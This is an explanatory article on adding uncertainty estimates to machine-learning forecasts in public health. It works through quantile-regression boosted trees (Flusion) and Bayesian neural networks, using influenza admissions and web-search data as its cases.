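# Uncertainty estimates for black-box machine learning predictions in public health

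## Why black-box models give a single number and what an uncertainty estimate adds

Public health researchers use machine learning to forecast epidemics, estimate air pollution where there are no monitors, and classify deaths by cause. They often use neural networks and gradient-boosted decision trees, which are called black-box models because they combine inputs through so many parameters that people cannot follow how they reach a prediction. In their usual form, these models return a point prediction, a single value or label with no range or probability attached. A health department that receives a forecast of 150 influenza admissions for next week cannot tell from that number whether 230 admissions would be surprising.

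For a predicted quantity, an uncertainty estimate is usually a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future observation with a stated probability, such as 80% or 95%. For a predicted label, it may be a probability, or a prediction set, which is a list that should contain the right label with a stated probability. Some methods build the estimate into the model from the start, while others add it to a finished model by studying its past errors. The estimate can be wrong, so forecasters also need ways to check it.

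### From many inputs to one number

A decision tree sorts cases into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the city reported more than 20 cases per 100,000 people yesterday, and predicts the same number for every case in a group. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence. The first makes a rough prediction, and each later tree predicts the errors that remain. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the trees' outputs. If three trees contribute 20, 3 and −1 after weighting, the prediction is 22.

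Sen, Stevens and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting daily COVID-19 cases with gradient boosted regression trees and other methods*, applied the technique to 25 US metropolitan areas. Their inputs included the counts of the previous seven days, a marker for weekends, a term for each city, and Apple's data on how often people asked for directions. Their equation for the case rate Y in a given city on a given day is

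Y = α₁f₁(X) + α₂f₂(X) + … + α_K f_K(X) + ε

where X stands for the inputs, each f is a tree, each α is its weight and ε is the error. The algorithm estimates the trees and the weights. It estimates nothing about ε, and the forecast leaves ε out. Over four weeks from November 15, 2020, the median error of the week-ahead forecasts was 9% in Indianapolis and 40% in Detroit. On the day of the forecast, though, each city had one number, and nothing marked Detroit's as the shakier.

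In a neural network, each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The next layer does the same with the results, and the last unit returns a single sum. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many passes through the data to reduce a measure of error. After training, the weights are fixed, so the same inputs always give the same output.

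### What squared error keeps and what it loses

The usual measure of error goes a long way to explain the missing range. Take all the cases that share the same inputs, and suppose their outcomes have mean μ and variance σ². If a model predicts the value c for all of them, its average squared error is

σ² + (c − μ)²

The model can change only c, so training pushes c towards μ. The spread σ² is constant in this sum, so it doesn't affect the final value of c. If one district has past counts of 90, 100 and 110 and another has 20, 100 and 180, the best prediction under squared error is 100 for both. Training on absolute error yields the median instead of the mean, and the median doesn't show the spread either.

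A range based on the average size of a model's training errors has the same width for every district, so it is too wide for steady districts and too narrow for erratic ones. It also tends to be too narrow overall, because a flexible model fits some of the noise in its training data and so makes smaller errors there than on new cases.

Older statistical models avoid the problem by assumption. ARIMA, a standard time-series method that forecasts from past values and past errors, treats the errors as draws from a bell curve and estimates its variance along with everything else. An interval follows at once, though it is only as good as the bell curve. Keshavamurthy, Pazdernik and colleagues (2025), in *Meeting Global Health Needs via Infectious Disease Forecasting*, met the difference in practice when they ran nine models on six diseases, among them brucellosis and Q fever, in eight countries.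 The three statistical models supplied 95% intervals with their forecasts. For the three tree-based models the team had to add intervals by bootstrapping, which resamples past errors many times, and for the three neural networks by quantile regression, which trains a model to output chosen quantiles. (A quantile is the value below which a stated share of outcomes should fall; one outcome in ten exceeds the 0.9 quantile.)

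### Why a score between 0 and 1 need not be a probability

Most classifiers return a score between 0 and 1 for each label, but this score can overstate the probability that the label is correct. The model computes the score by passing a raw output z through a function such as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With unlimited data and a model of the right form, minimizing the usual training loss would drive the score to the true probability. But real training sets are finite, and once a flexible model classifies every training case correctly, it can lower the loss further just by scaling up its raw outputs. Doubling z from 2 to 4 raises the score from 0.88 to 0.98 without changing the label or strengthening the evidence for it.

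What a score means also depends on the mix of cases in the training data. Suppose a team trains a classifier on equal numbers of people with and without a disease, then uses it in a population where 2% have it. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 in the training sample. In the population, the odds are 4 × (0.02/0.98), or about 0.08, a probability of roughly 7.5%.

The common measures of a classifier do not reveal either fault. The most familiar, the area under the ROC curve, depends only on whether sick people tend to get higher scores than healthy ones, so dividing every score by ten would not change it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a model that is 95% confident in the wrong label gives false assurance, and its error may go unquestioned, whereas a report of high uncertainty lets a person intervene.

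### Sources of variability behind a health prediction

Even a perfect model of influenza would be off in individual weeks because of chance. If a county averages 25 admissions a week and people fall ill independently of each other, the weekly count has a standard deviation of 5.

Reporting also introduces errors. Sen and colleagues traced sudden peaks in Atlanta, Boston, Cleveland and Houston to faults in data collection, most often a backlog of old cases that arrived all at once. Hospital data have gaps too, so forecasts based on them start from incorrect counts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) includes a note on reporting in its weekly influenza forecasts. In the December 4, 2026 edition of *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), the note listed more than 30 states, Washington D.C. and Puerto Rico where fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for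 the latest week.

Limited training data is a third source of uncertainty. Keshavamurthy and colleagues first trained their models on monthly counts from 2014 to 2016, so each region had at most 36 observations, compared with an average of 2,326 input features. Another three years of data from the same places would have produced different models and forecasts.

The model may also have the wrong form. Sen and colleagues compared their boosted trees with the classic SIR model of epidemics, which moves people between three groups (susceptible, infected, removed) at rates that they held constant. In New York, where the first wave had been extreme, the SIR model's median error in late 2020 was 100%, and none of its daily forecasts came within 20% of the actual value. The boosted trees had a median error of 14% there. But the trees' output is a sum of fixed values learned from past counts, so it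 flattens out when an epidemic grows larger than every earlier wave.

Finally, conditions change after a model is trained, a problem known as distribution shift. In the same study, SARIMA, a seasonal version of ARIMA, had a median error of 54% for month-ahead forecasts in Los Angeles in January 2021 and 210% in February, when cases were falling fast. The boosted trees also did not forecast February well. A milder case occurred in the 2025–26 influenza season, when accuracy declined during rapid changes in admissions, according to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026). Shift can also come from a change of place, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that moves to a different hospital.

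Suppose the health department's forecast of 150 admissions turns out 80 too low. The error could come from chance, a backlog from an earlier week, too short a data record, a curve of the wrong shape, or a new strain. More years of data would help with a short record but not with a backlog, which requires faster reporting from hospitals. If the curve has the wrong shape, the team has to change the model, and the only protection against chance variation is spare capacity. The forecast and the error are each a single number that doesn't separate these causes, so the department can't tell from them which remedy to fund.

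### Dividing the spread: the law of total variance

Statisticians commonly group these sources under two headings. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the outcome that remains even if the model is right. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model or its parameters, and more data can reduce it. The law of total variance puts the two in one equation. If M stands for the model, and several models are plausible, then

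Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

The total variance of the outcome is the average noise variance across the models plus the variance of the models' predictions around their mean.

If three equally plausible models predict 8, 10 and 12 cases, each with a noise variance of 4, the mean prediction is 10 and the variance between the predictions is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. Adding the noise variance gives a total variance of 6.67. A forecaster who used only the middle model would give a 95% interval of about 6.1 to 13.9 cases. Including the disagreement between the models widens the interval to about 4.9 to 15.1, if a bell curve is a fair approximation.

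The division matters because it shows whether more data could narrow the interval. If all three models predicted 10 and each had a noise variance of 6.67, the total variance and the interval would be the same, but more data on the same inputs would not narrow it. In the original example, enough data to identify the right model would reduce the variance from 6.67 to 4.

The equation covers only the models included in it. Three models that use the same faulty reports can agree perfectly and all be wrong, in which case the disagreement term is zero. Gillis and Trappenberg call the border between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of model and the inputs. For example, week-to-week swings in admissions count as noise in a model without data on school holidays, but part of that noise becomes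 predictable once a researcher adds the holidays. A later case on fine-particle air pollution uses a finer split, into three parts.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of prediction intervals that contain the outcome. Nominal coverage is the intended share, and empirical coverage is the observed share. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports a gap between the two for Influpaint, a neural network entered in the American influenza forecasting exercise. In the model's first season, 2022–23, its 50% intervals contained the outcome only 36% of the time. The paper attributes the poor calibration to a mismatch in the early algorithm where observed and generated weeks joined, and the model's results improved markedly in later seasons.

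Calibration is the broader idea of agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated forecaster's 50% intervals contain the true value half the time, and its 90% intervals contain it nine times in ten. For a classifier, calibration means that about 70% of people who receive a score of 0.7 have the disease.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster could give the same range every week of every winter, wide enough to include 95% of past counts, and achieve good coverage without helping anyone plan. A useful forecast also needs sharpness, meaning narrow intervals. Among calibrated forecasts, the sharper one is better, but sharpness has no value without calibration. In early December 2026, CDC expected between 14,200 and 53,300 influenza admissions for the week ending December 19, so the upper end was almost four times the lower. Three weeks ahead,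 at the start of a season, a narrower range could well have been falsely precise.

### Scoring an interval

The interval score combines width and coverage in one number, and lower is better. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, the score is the width u − l, plus a penalty of 2/α for every unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval. An 80% interval has α = 0.2, so the penalty is 10 per unit. If the interval runs from 100 to 200 and the outcome is 230, the score is 100 + 10 × 30 = 400. If the outcome is 170, the score is 100, the width alone. A wider interval of 60 to 240 would score 180 for either outcome.

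The factor 2/α determines how much probability a forecaster should leave outside the interval. For an 80% interval, the factor is 10. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds one point to the penalty for width, but removes ten points from the penalty for missing whenever the outcome lies above the interval. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of an outcome above the interval exceeds 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by leaving 10% of the probability on each side and 80% inside the interval.

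The weighted interval score (WIS) averages this over several intervals and adds the error of the median, the middle of the forecast. With K intervals, a median m and an outcome y,

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × (interval score)] / (K + ½)

where the sum runs over the K intervals. With a median of 150 and the single interval from 100 to 200, an outcome of 230 gives (40 + 40)/1.5 = 53.3. For a bare point prediction the WIS is simply the absolute error, here 80. If the outcome had been exactly 150, the point prediction would have scored 0 and the interval forecast 6.7. Admitting uncertainty thus costs a little in good weeks and saves a good deal in bad ones. Evaluators often divide a model's mean WIS by that of a simple baseline, as *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* does for three influenza seasons; a ratio below 1 means that the model beat the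 baseline.

### What FluSight asks of forecasters

Influpaint was entered in FluSight, the American forecast hub that CDC has run since 2013, according to *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*. Many teams send forecasts in one format, and CDC combines and scores them. The main target is the weekly number of laboratory-confirmed influenza hospital admissions for the country, every state, Washington D.C. and Puerto Rico. Teams give 23 quantiles for each number, which *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* lists as 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, 0.975 and 0.99. These give the median and 11 nested intervals, from 10% to 98%, that the WIS needs. The 2024–25 season had 53 regions and three weekly horizons, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, so a full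 submission held 53 × 3 × 23 = 3,657 numbers a week. The rules for 2025–26, in CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*, set a deadline of 11 p.m. Eastern Time each Wednesday, made every target optional, and added new targets such as influenza's share of emergency visits. They also encouraged teams to allow for uncertainty in the reported counts themselves.

### How often health studies leave uncertainty out

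FluSight teams supply quantiles because the submission format requires them. Journal papers have no such requirement, and most leave uncertainty out. *Advancing Early Warning Systems for Malaria* (Mategula, Gichuki and colleagues, 2025) examined 30 studies published between January 2012 and January 2024. Seven reported some measure of uncertainty, but none of the nine machine-learning studies did. Model opacity cannot be the whole explanation, because 13 of the 20 statistical studies reported no measure either, and eight of those 13 used time-series methods that ordinarily produce an interval with the forecast.

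*Recent advances in machine learning and Bayesian modeling for tropical disease prediction* (Jaya and Khan, 2026) reviewed 97 studies from 2025. Machine learning accounted for 25 of the 28 studies on forecasting and early warning, while researchers used Bayesian models, which state their uncertainty as probabilities, mainly for risk maps and for analysing the causes of disease. Machine learning, which less often provides an uncertainty range, therefore dominates the task in which officials most need one. The five measures that the machine-learning studies reported most often all assess the accuracy of point predictions or labels, and none checks coverage or calibration.

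Studies of classifiers have a similar gap, because many do not report calibration. In *From surveillance to intelligence*, Rabbani, El-Tanani and colleagues (2026) appraised 41 studies that used machine learning on antimicrobial resistance. Of these, 31 reported how well the model separated resistant from susceptible cases, but only five reported calibration. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* cites earlier reviews with similar findings. One covered 23 studies from emergency departments, few of which reported calibration. Another rated all 57 machine-learning studies of COVID-19 prediction at high risk of bias, partly for not reporting calibration.

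Reviews in neighbouring fields found similar figures. *Artificial Intelligence in Electrochemical Sensing* found that 111 of 133 studies of sensors that measure substances in a sample gave a single concentration and no measure of confidence. *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR*, which covers models that predict whether a drug will disturb the heart, found an explicit uncertainty method in six of 155. These counts cannot be combined into one rate because some reviewers looked for an interval, some for a calibration check and some for a named method. Rabbani and colleagues also warn against reading their count as an estimate for the whole literature. Reporting an interval does not show that it contains the true value as often as it should. Keshavamurthy and colleagues checked this by measuring the coverage of their 95% intervals for every model.

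## Boosted trees that predict quantiles: US influenza admissions

Flusion, the top-ranked FluSight model of 2023–24, used boosted trees to produce the 23 quantiles that the hub requests. Its developers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the software company JMP, used quantile regression with separate trees for every quantile, rather than adding a range to a finished point forecast. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Flusion* the model, its record in a live season, and a series of experiments in which they removed one part at a time. Some of the reduced versions produced intervals that were far too narrow.

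### A loss that leads to a quantile

Quantile regression keeps the trees but replaces squared error with a different measure. For a quantile level α, a prediction q and an outcome z, the quantile loss (or pinball loss) is

α × (z − q) if the outcome is above the prediction, and

(1 − α) × (q − z) if the outcome is below it.

At the 0.9 level, an outcome 30 above the prediction costs 27 points, and an outcome 30 below it costs only 3. Training therefore pushes the prediction upwards, but not without limit. Suppose the prediction rises by one unit. Whenever the outcome lies above it, the loss falls by α, and whenever the outcome lies below it, the loss rises by 1 − α. If F(q) is the probability that the outcome is at or below q, the expected change is

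(1 − α) × F(q) − α × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − α

Raising the prediction q lowers the expected loss while F(q) is below α and increases it once F(q) is above α. The expected loss is therefore smallest where F(q) = α, which defines the α quantile.

Under squared error, both districts from the earlier example received a prediction of 100, although past counts were 90, 100 and 110 in the steady district and 20, 100 and 180 in the erratic one. With quantile loss at the 0.9 level, predicting 100 for the steady district gives a total loss of 1 + 0 + 9 = 10, while predicting 110 gives 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, the lowest possible. The best prediction for the erratic district is 180. At the 0.1 level the best predictions are 90 and 20, so the 80% intervals run from 90 to 110 and from 20 to 180. One weakness of the example is that, with only three past counts, the 0.99 quantiles are also 110 and 180, because predicting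 above the largest past count would only increase the loss.

Boosting works with this loss much as it does with squared error. If 20% of the outcomes in a group of cases lie above the current prediction of the 0.9 quantile, twice the intended 10%, the next tree raises the prediction for that group.

The WIS turns out to be an average of these losses. Ray and colleagues write it as

WIS = (1/K) × Σ 2 × (quantile loss)

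where the sum runs over the K quantiles. The forecast in the earlier WIS example had a median of 150 and an 80% interval from 100 to 200, which makes three quantiles, and the outcome was 230. The losses are 0.1 × 130 = 13, 0.5 × 80 = 40 and 0.9 × 30 = 27. Twice their average is 53.3, the same figure as before. A team that trains on the quantile loss is therefore training on something very close to the score that FluSight uses to rank it.

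### Borrowing seasons from older records

FluSight's target is the count of influenza admissions that hospitals report to the National Healthcare Safety Network. Reporting began in 2020, and there was very little influenza in the first two years, so the data included only one ordinary winter when the 2023–24 season started.

Ray and colleagues added two longer records. FluSurv-NET reports admissions per 100,000 people around selected hospitals and provided 11 usable seasons. ILI+ estimates the share of doctor visits due to influenza by multiplying the share of patients with flu-like symptoms by the share of laboratory tests that are positive. The team left out the 2009 pandemic and the two COVID-19 winters with little influenza, and also left summers out of the data for the tree models.

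The three records use different units, so the team put them on a common scale. They converted admissions to rates per 100,000 people, took the fourth root of every record, divided by the 95th percentile for the place and source, and subtracted the mean. The fourth root keeps large midwinter swings from dominating the fit. Quantiles can be converted back to the original scale by reversing these steps. For example, if 90% of the fourth roots are below 2, then 90% of the rates are below 16. This generally doesn't work for means, since the mean of the rates 1 and 16 is 8.5, but the mean of their fourth roots is 1.5, which converts back to about 5.1.

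The trees predicted the change since the latest report, and the team added the latest value back. This is a sensible choice for boosted trees. Their predictions are sums of fixed values, with an upper limit set by the training data, but adding a limited change to a record-high count can still give a new record.

Another team dealt with the same shortage by using other data to estimate admissions for earlier years. According to *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*, the team's ensemble came third in CDC's ranking for 2023–24, behind Flusion and the official FluSight ensemble.

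### From 114 inputs to 23 quantiles

Each training case was one place, one data source and one week, described by 114 inputs. Of these, 65 only identified the location. Another 39 described the recent curve: the latest value, short running averages, and the level, slope and curvature of lines and parabolas fitted to the last three to six weeks, plus the same figures from one and two weeks earlier. The other ten were the source, the type of area, its population, the week of the season, the distance from Christmas, the forecast horizon and similar inputs. In a fit from January 2024, the trees split most often on the week of the season, the population, the latest value, the forecast horizon and the distance from Christmas.

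The team used LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, with its default settings. For each of the 23 quantile levels, they fitted 100 sets of trees, each on a random 70% of the seasons, and took the median of the 100 results. Each weekly forecast therefore used 2,300 fits. They pooled the training data from all places and sources, so a sharp rise in Ohio in 2014 could inform a forecast for Texas in 2024. However, the inputs for Texas described only Texas and didn't include that week's conditions in other states, such as Oklahoma.

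Flusion combined these trees with two other models. The first, added in the eighth week of the season, was a version of the trees without the inputs that measure the current level of influenza. The second was a Bayesian autoregressive model that used only the admissions record and forecast each place's next value from its previous eight and a marker for Christmas. All places shared the same coefficients, but each had its own noise variance, since small states have more erratic counts. At each quantile level, Flusion's forecast was the mean of the three models' values. For example, if their 0.9 quantiles were 180, 200 and 220, Flusion's was 200.

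### The 2023–24 season

Ray and colleagues scored the forecasts that FluSight teams submitted live for the states, Washington D.C. and Puerto Rico, from the current week to three weeks ahead. They compared each pair of models on the forecasts both had submitted, then scaled the resulting relative WIS so that a flat baseline, which repeats the latest count, scores 1. Lower scores are better. Flusion scored 0.610 and the official ensemble 0.731.

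CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* scored the logarithms of the counts so that large states did not dominate. Flusion again ranked first, and was the only one of 28 contributed models to beat the ensemble. Because Flusion led on both scales, its lead did not depend on a few populous states.

Flusion's 95% intervals contained the outcome 96.7% of the time and its 50% intervals 58.3% of the time, so they were somewhat too wide. This was mainly because the lower quantiles were too low. The upper quantiles, which matter more to a hospital planning for a bad week, were fairly well calibrated. All 26 other contributed models in the comparison had overconfident 95% intervals, which covered between 42.9% and 94.0% of outcomes.

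Flusion's errors came at turning points. On February 3, 2024, it forecast a continued decline in New York, Pennsylvania and Michigan, but all three had a second peak in late February or early March. Flusion made the same error in most northern states with two peaks, and the official ensemble also missed the second peaks.

Corrections to the data were another source of error. The trees were trained on final counts, but each forecast had to start from the latest provisional count. For the week ending October 7, 2023, Washington state first reported 43 admissions, and the final figure was 4. Ray and colleagues repeated the scoring without the 265 of the 1,590 combinations of place and date in which a later correction changed the count by 10 or more. Flusion's relative WIS improved to 0.575, but the coverage of its 95% intervals barely changed, to 97.1%. The corrections therefore reduced accuracy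 somewhat but explain little about the width of the intervals.

### What happened when the team removed parts

After the season, the team refitted reduced versions of the model for every week, using only data that had been available at the time. The full model's scores differ slightly here because its final design is used for the whole season.

| Version | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
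|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flusion | 0.622 | 55.8% | 96.3% |
| Main trees alone | 0.625 | 52.9% | 94.7% |
| Autoregressive model alone | 0.815 | 48.5% | 91.7% |
| Main trees, one model per state | 0.780 | 32.7% | 89.1% |
| Main trees, admissions record only | 0.857 | 36.1% | 83.8% |
| Flat baseline | 1.000 | 28.2% | 88.8% |

The main trees accounted for almost all of the ensemble's performance. On their own they would have ranked first that season, and they were better calibrated than the full ensemble. One likely reason for the ensemble's worse calibration is that averaging the three models' forecasts partly cancels their errors but does not reduce their average interval width, so the combined interval is wider than it needs to be.

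The two lower tree versions have the same loss function, program and inputs, yet their intervals are much too narrow. The 95% intervals of the version trained only on admissions missed 16% of outcomes, more than the flat baseline's did. With 53 places and about 30 weeks, that version had some 1,600 counts for a single winter, but almost all of its data came from one epidemic. That epidemic, the 2022–23 wave, peaked in early December, more than three weeks earlier than the next one, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*. Data from 53 places in one early wave give little information about how much winters differ from each other, so the trees' intervals reflected only the variation within that winter.

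The state-by-state version had many seasons but few rows for each model. Its 50% intervals contained the outcome only a third of the time, as we would expect when a flexible model fits noise in its training data.

Both failures are consistent with the argument about the loss, which holds only for the distribution that produced the training data and requires enough data to estimate that distribution. The loss does not measure coverage on new cases, so quantile trees have no coverage guarantee. Conformal prediction, which a later case applies to influenza forecasts, adds a correction based on errors in cases outside the training set. The good result of 94.7% also came from a fairly easy test. CDC describes 2023–24 as a moderately severe season whose timing and size were within the range of the years before COVID-19, so the older records were a good guide to it.

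A smaller experiment also fits the view that, for this purpose, many winters of crude data are more useful than one winter of clean data. The team had corrected the older records, for instance by using test results to remove patients with other illnesses from the doctor-visit data. Without these corrections the trees did slightly better, with a relative WIS of 0.600 and 94.0% coverage at the 95% level.

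### A season outside the record

Ray and colleagues caution that they report on a single season and that their results might not hold in an influenza pandemic. The next winter differed considerably from the one they studied, though it was not a pandemic. Weekly admissions peaked above 50,000 in 2024–25, compared with fewer than 25,000 the year before, and there were two national peaks several weeks apart.

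Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, had by then followed Flusion in adding the two older records to its training data. According to Delphi's *season summary 2025*, its models forecast the downturn far too early, as did those of other teams that scored well. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* suggests that Delphi's forecasts from the start of that winter showed a modest rise and then a fall probably because the model had learned from earlier seasons with lower and earlier peaks. Older records give a model a wider range of winters to learn from, but 2024–25 was still a poor match for them.

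Two rankings of that season put other models first. Delphi ranks PSI-PROF first by mean WIS, at 128.6 against 140.8 for the official ensemble. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* ranks its own model, Influpaint, first of 36 by mean WIS but 11th by relative WIS. A plain mean depends on which weeks and places a team chose to forecast, so the relative score is the safer guide. Influpaint's 90% intervals contained only 52.6% of outcomes, so a model can rank well on an average score and still have intervals that planners should not trust. Delphi also notes that most models' outermost quantiles were too narrow that winter.

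CDC listed Flusion among the hub's contributing models in February 2026, and a chart of national forecasts from CDC (2026) still included it at the end of May. Its continued use is not evidence about its coverage, and the 96.7% figure reflects only one moderate winter.

### What the width leaves out

The width of a Flusion interval, say 100 to 200 admissions, does not show where the uncertainty comes from. Similar weeks in the past may have had very different outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty), or there may have been too little training data to estimate the quantiles well (epistemic uncertainty). Flusion takes the median of 100 fits for each quantile, which discards some information about epistemic uncertainty. For example, if the fits for the 0.9 quantile range from 215 to 225 in one state and from 160 to 280 in another, but the median is 220 in both, the two states get the same upper limit,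 although it is far less certain in the second.

Averaging the three models' quantiles similarly leaves out the disagreement between them. In the earlier example of three models that predict 8, 10 and 12 cases, the averaged quantiles give a 95% interval of 6.1 to 13.9, the same as the middle model's alone. Including the disagreement widened the interval to 4.9 to 15.1. A mixture of the three distributions, which forecasters call a linear pool, would also include it. FluSight computed both kinds of ensemble in 2023–24 and found very similar scores, with slightly better calibration for the linear pool. Leaving out the disagreement did not hurt Flusion's coverage that winter, because the component models' intervals were already wide enough.

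The more serious gap is in weeks unlike any in the training data. A tree puts every case into one of its groups. If the last split on a branch is at a latest rate of 10 per 100,000, a state at 11 and a state at 40 land in the same group and receive the same spread unless other trees separate them. No tree can separate them if no training case came near 40. The state at 40 then gets an interval as narrow as the one for the state at 11, when officials have most reason to doubt it.

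### Quantiles that cross

Since each level has its own trees, the 23 values can come out in the wrong order. One set of trees may put the 0.9 quantile at 210 while another puts the 0.95 quantile at 205. The forecast then gives at least a 95% chance of no more than 205 admissions but only a 90% chance of no more than 210, which is impossible. Taking the median of 100 fits removes many of these misorderings but can't rule them out. They are most likely in the tails, where neighbouring levels depend on a few extreme weeks.

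The usual repair is to sort the values, which never worsens the WIS. For a predicted value q at level α and an outcome z, the quantile loss is α × (z − q), plus q − z if q exceeds z. Summed over all levels, sorting changes only the total of α × q. That total is largest, and the loss therefore smallest, when higher levels have higher values. In the example, swapping 210 and 205 lowers the combined loss by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 whatever the outcome. Sorting makes the forecast coherent, but it does not fix an interval that was already too narrow.

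### Other ways to get a spread from boosted trees

The simplest alternative is to train one model for the median and take the spread from its past errors. Flusion included such a model in the first week of the season. It drew at random from its errors on cases outside its training data and added them to the median forecast. The team dropped it after that week because its intervals seemed too wide, though they did not test this formally. They suspected the cause was pooling errors across places and data sources with very different amounts of noise. Large errors from a small state with erratic data would widen the interval for a large state with steadier data. Resampling within similar places would avoid this but would leave fewer errors to draw from.

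NGBoost, a boosting method from Stanford University, uses trees to predict the parameters of a probability distribution. For a bell curve, these are the mean and standard deviation, which both vary with the inputs. All the quantiles come from one curve, so they can't cross, and the outer ones don't depend on a few extreme cases. But the forecast will be poor if the assumed shape is wrong. Weekly admissions can double but can't fall below zero, so a symmetrical curve would fit the raw counts badly. A forecaster would need a skewed distribution or a transformation like Flusion's fourth root.

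Neither approach separates noise from uncertainty about the model, but ensembles built with CatBoost, another boosting program, can. The forecaster trains several randomized models that each predict a mean and a variance, then uses the law of total variance to split the total variance into noise and disagreement between models. The disagreement will still be too small if all the models were trained on the same few winters, because trees trained on data with the same largest value level off at about the same prediction.

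## Neural networks with Bayesian layers, dropout and ensembles: influenza from web searches

Flusion's quantile trees give a range but do not show how much of it comes from noise and how much from uncertainty about the model. Neural networks can estimate the two parts separately. Morris, Hayes and colleagues (2023) did this for influenza-like illness in the United States in *Neural network models for influenza forecasting with associated uncertainty*. CDC measures influenza-like illness as the percentage of outpatient visits for fever with a cough or sore throat, and its figures reach forecasters about two weeks late. People search the web for symptoms and remedies as soon as they fall ill, and search counts are available within a day, so the team used them alongside CDC's figures.

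### From search terms to a forecast

The data were weekly illness rates from the 2004/05 to 2018/19 seasons and the daily frequency of 20,856 health-related Google searches. For each test season, the team scored every search term on how closely it had followed the illness rate over the previous five seasons and on how close its meaning was to influenza. The second score helps exclude terms that merely become popular every winter. They kept up to 150 terms with the highest combined scores. Because the search data were daily, they drew a smooth curve through the weekly illness rates and read off a value for each day.

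They compared three networks, each given 56 days of illness rates and search frequencies as input. A feedforward network treated the input as one long list and ignored the order of the days. A simple recurrent network read the days in sequence, updating a running summary, and forecast the illness rate on one target day. An iterative recurrent network forecast the illness rate and the search frequencies for the next day, took those forecasts as its next input, and continued day by day up to the target. Where real search data were already available, it used them instead of its own forecasts.

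The forecast horizon starts at the last published rate. Because rates are published two weeks late, a 14-day forecast estimates today's rate, and a 28-day forecast reaches only two weeks into the future.

### A second output for the noise

Each network has two outputs, a forecast ŷ and a standard deviation σ for the noise around it. Nobody can observe the true noise, so the network has to learn σ from its own errors. Squared error can't teach it this, so the team trained on the negative log-likelihood, which for an outcome y is

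½ (y − ŷ)²/σ² + ½ log(2πσ²)

The first part of the loss increases with the size of the error relative to σ, and the second increases with σ. If the forecast is off by 0.5 percentage points, the loss is 11.1 for σ = 0.1, 0.7 for σ = 0.5, and 1.6 for σ = 2. The best σ therefore matches the typical error for similar inputs, and it can be larger in January than in October.

### A distribution over the weights

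The noise estimate treats the network's weights as fixed, though different training data would have produced different weights. A Bayesian neural network accounts for this with a posterior distribution over the weights, which combines a prior (a distribution chosen before seeing the data) with how well each set of weights fits the data. Computing the exact posterior requires integrating over every possible combination of weights, which is infeasible for a network of any useful size.

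Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution and adjusts it to be as close as possible. Morris and colleagues gave each weight a bell curve, so training had to find a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of one value. At every training step, the computer draws one set of weights from the current bell curves, makes forecasts, and calculates the negative log-likelihood. It then adds a penalty for moving away from the prior. For a weight with mean μ and standard deviation s, and a prior centred on zero with standard deviation p, the penalty is

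log(p/s) + (s² + μ²)/(2p²) − ½

With a prior standard deviation of p = 0.1, a weight that stays at its prior adds nothing to the KL penalty. Moving its mean from 0 to 0.2 and narrowing its standard deviation to 0.05 adds 2.3, so training makes this change only if it improves the fit by more than 2.3. A weight about which the data contain little information therefore stays close to its prior.

To make a forecast, the team drew many sets of weights and ran the network once with each. The variance of the resulting forecasts measures model uncertainty, and the average of the σ² values measures noise. By the law of total variance, their sum is the total variance. The team added draws ten at a time until the mean forecast changed by no more than 0.1%.

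Only the last layer of each network was Bayesian, because this made training faster and more stable. The earlier layers, which turn rates and searches into useful features, had fixed weights and contributed no uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a fully variational network has twice as many parameters to train and still tends to understate uncertainty. Very different sets of weights can fit the same data, but the usual approximation covers only the region around one of them.

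### Four seasons of forecasts

The test covered the 2015/16 to 2018/19 seasons, with training only on earlier data. The table gives averages over the four seasons. Skill is roughly the probability that a forecast gave to values near the true rate, so higher is better.

| Network | Mean absolute error, 14 days | Skill, 14 days | Mean absolute error, 28 days | Skill, 28 days | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
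| Iterative recurrent | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.43 | Closest to nominal coverage, less so at 28 days |
| Simple recurrent | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.24 | Too narrow |
| Feedforward | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.29 | Too wide |

In the 2017/18 season, the simple recurrent and feedforward networks had almost the same mean error at 28 days, 1.05 and 1.07 percentage points. But the simple recurrent network had a worse negative log-likelihood, 3.82 against 1.80, because its large errors came with small standard deviations.

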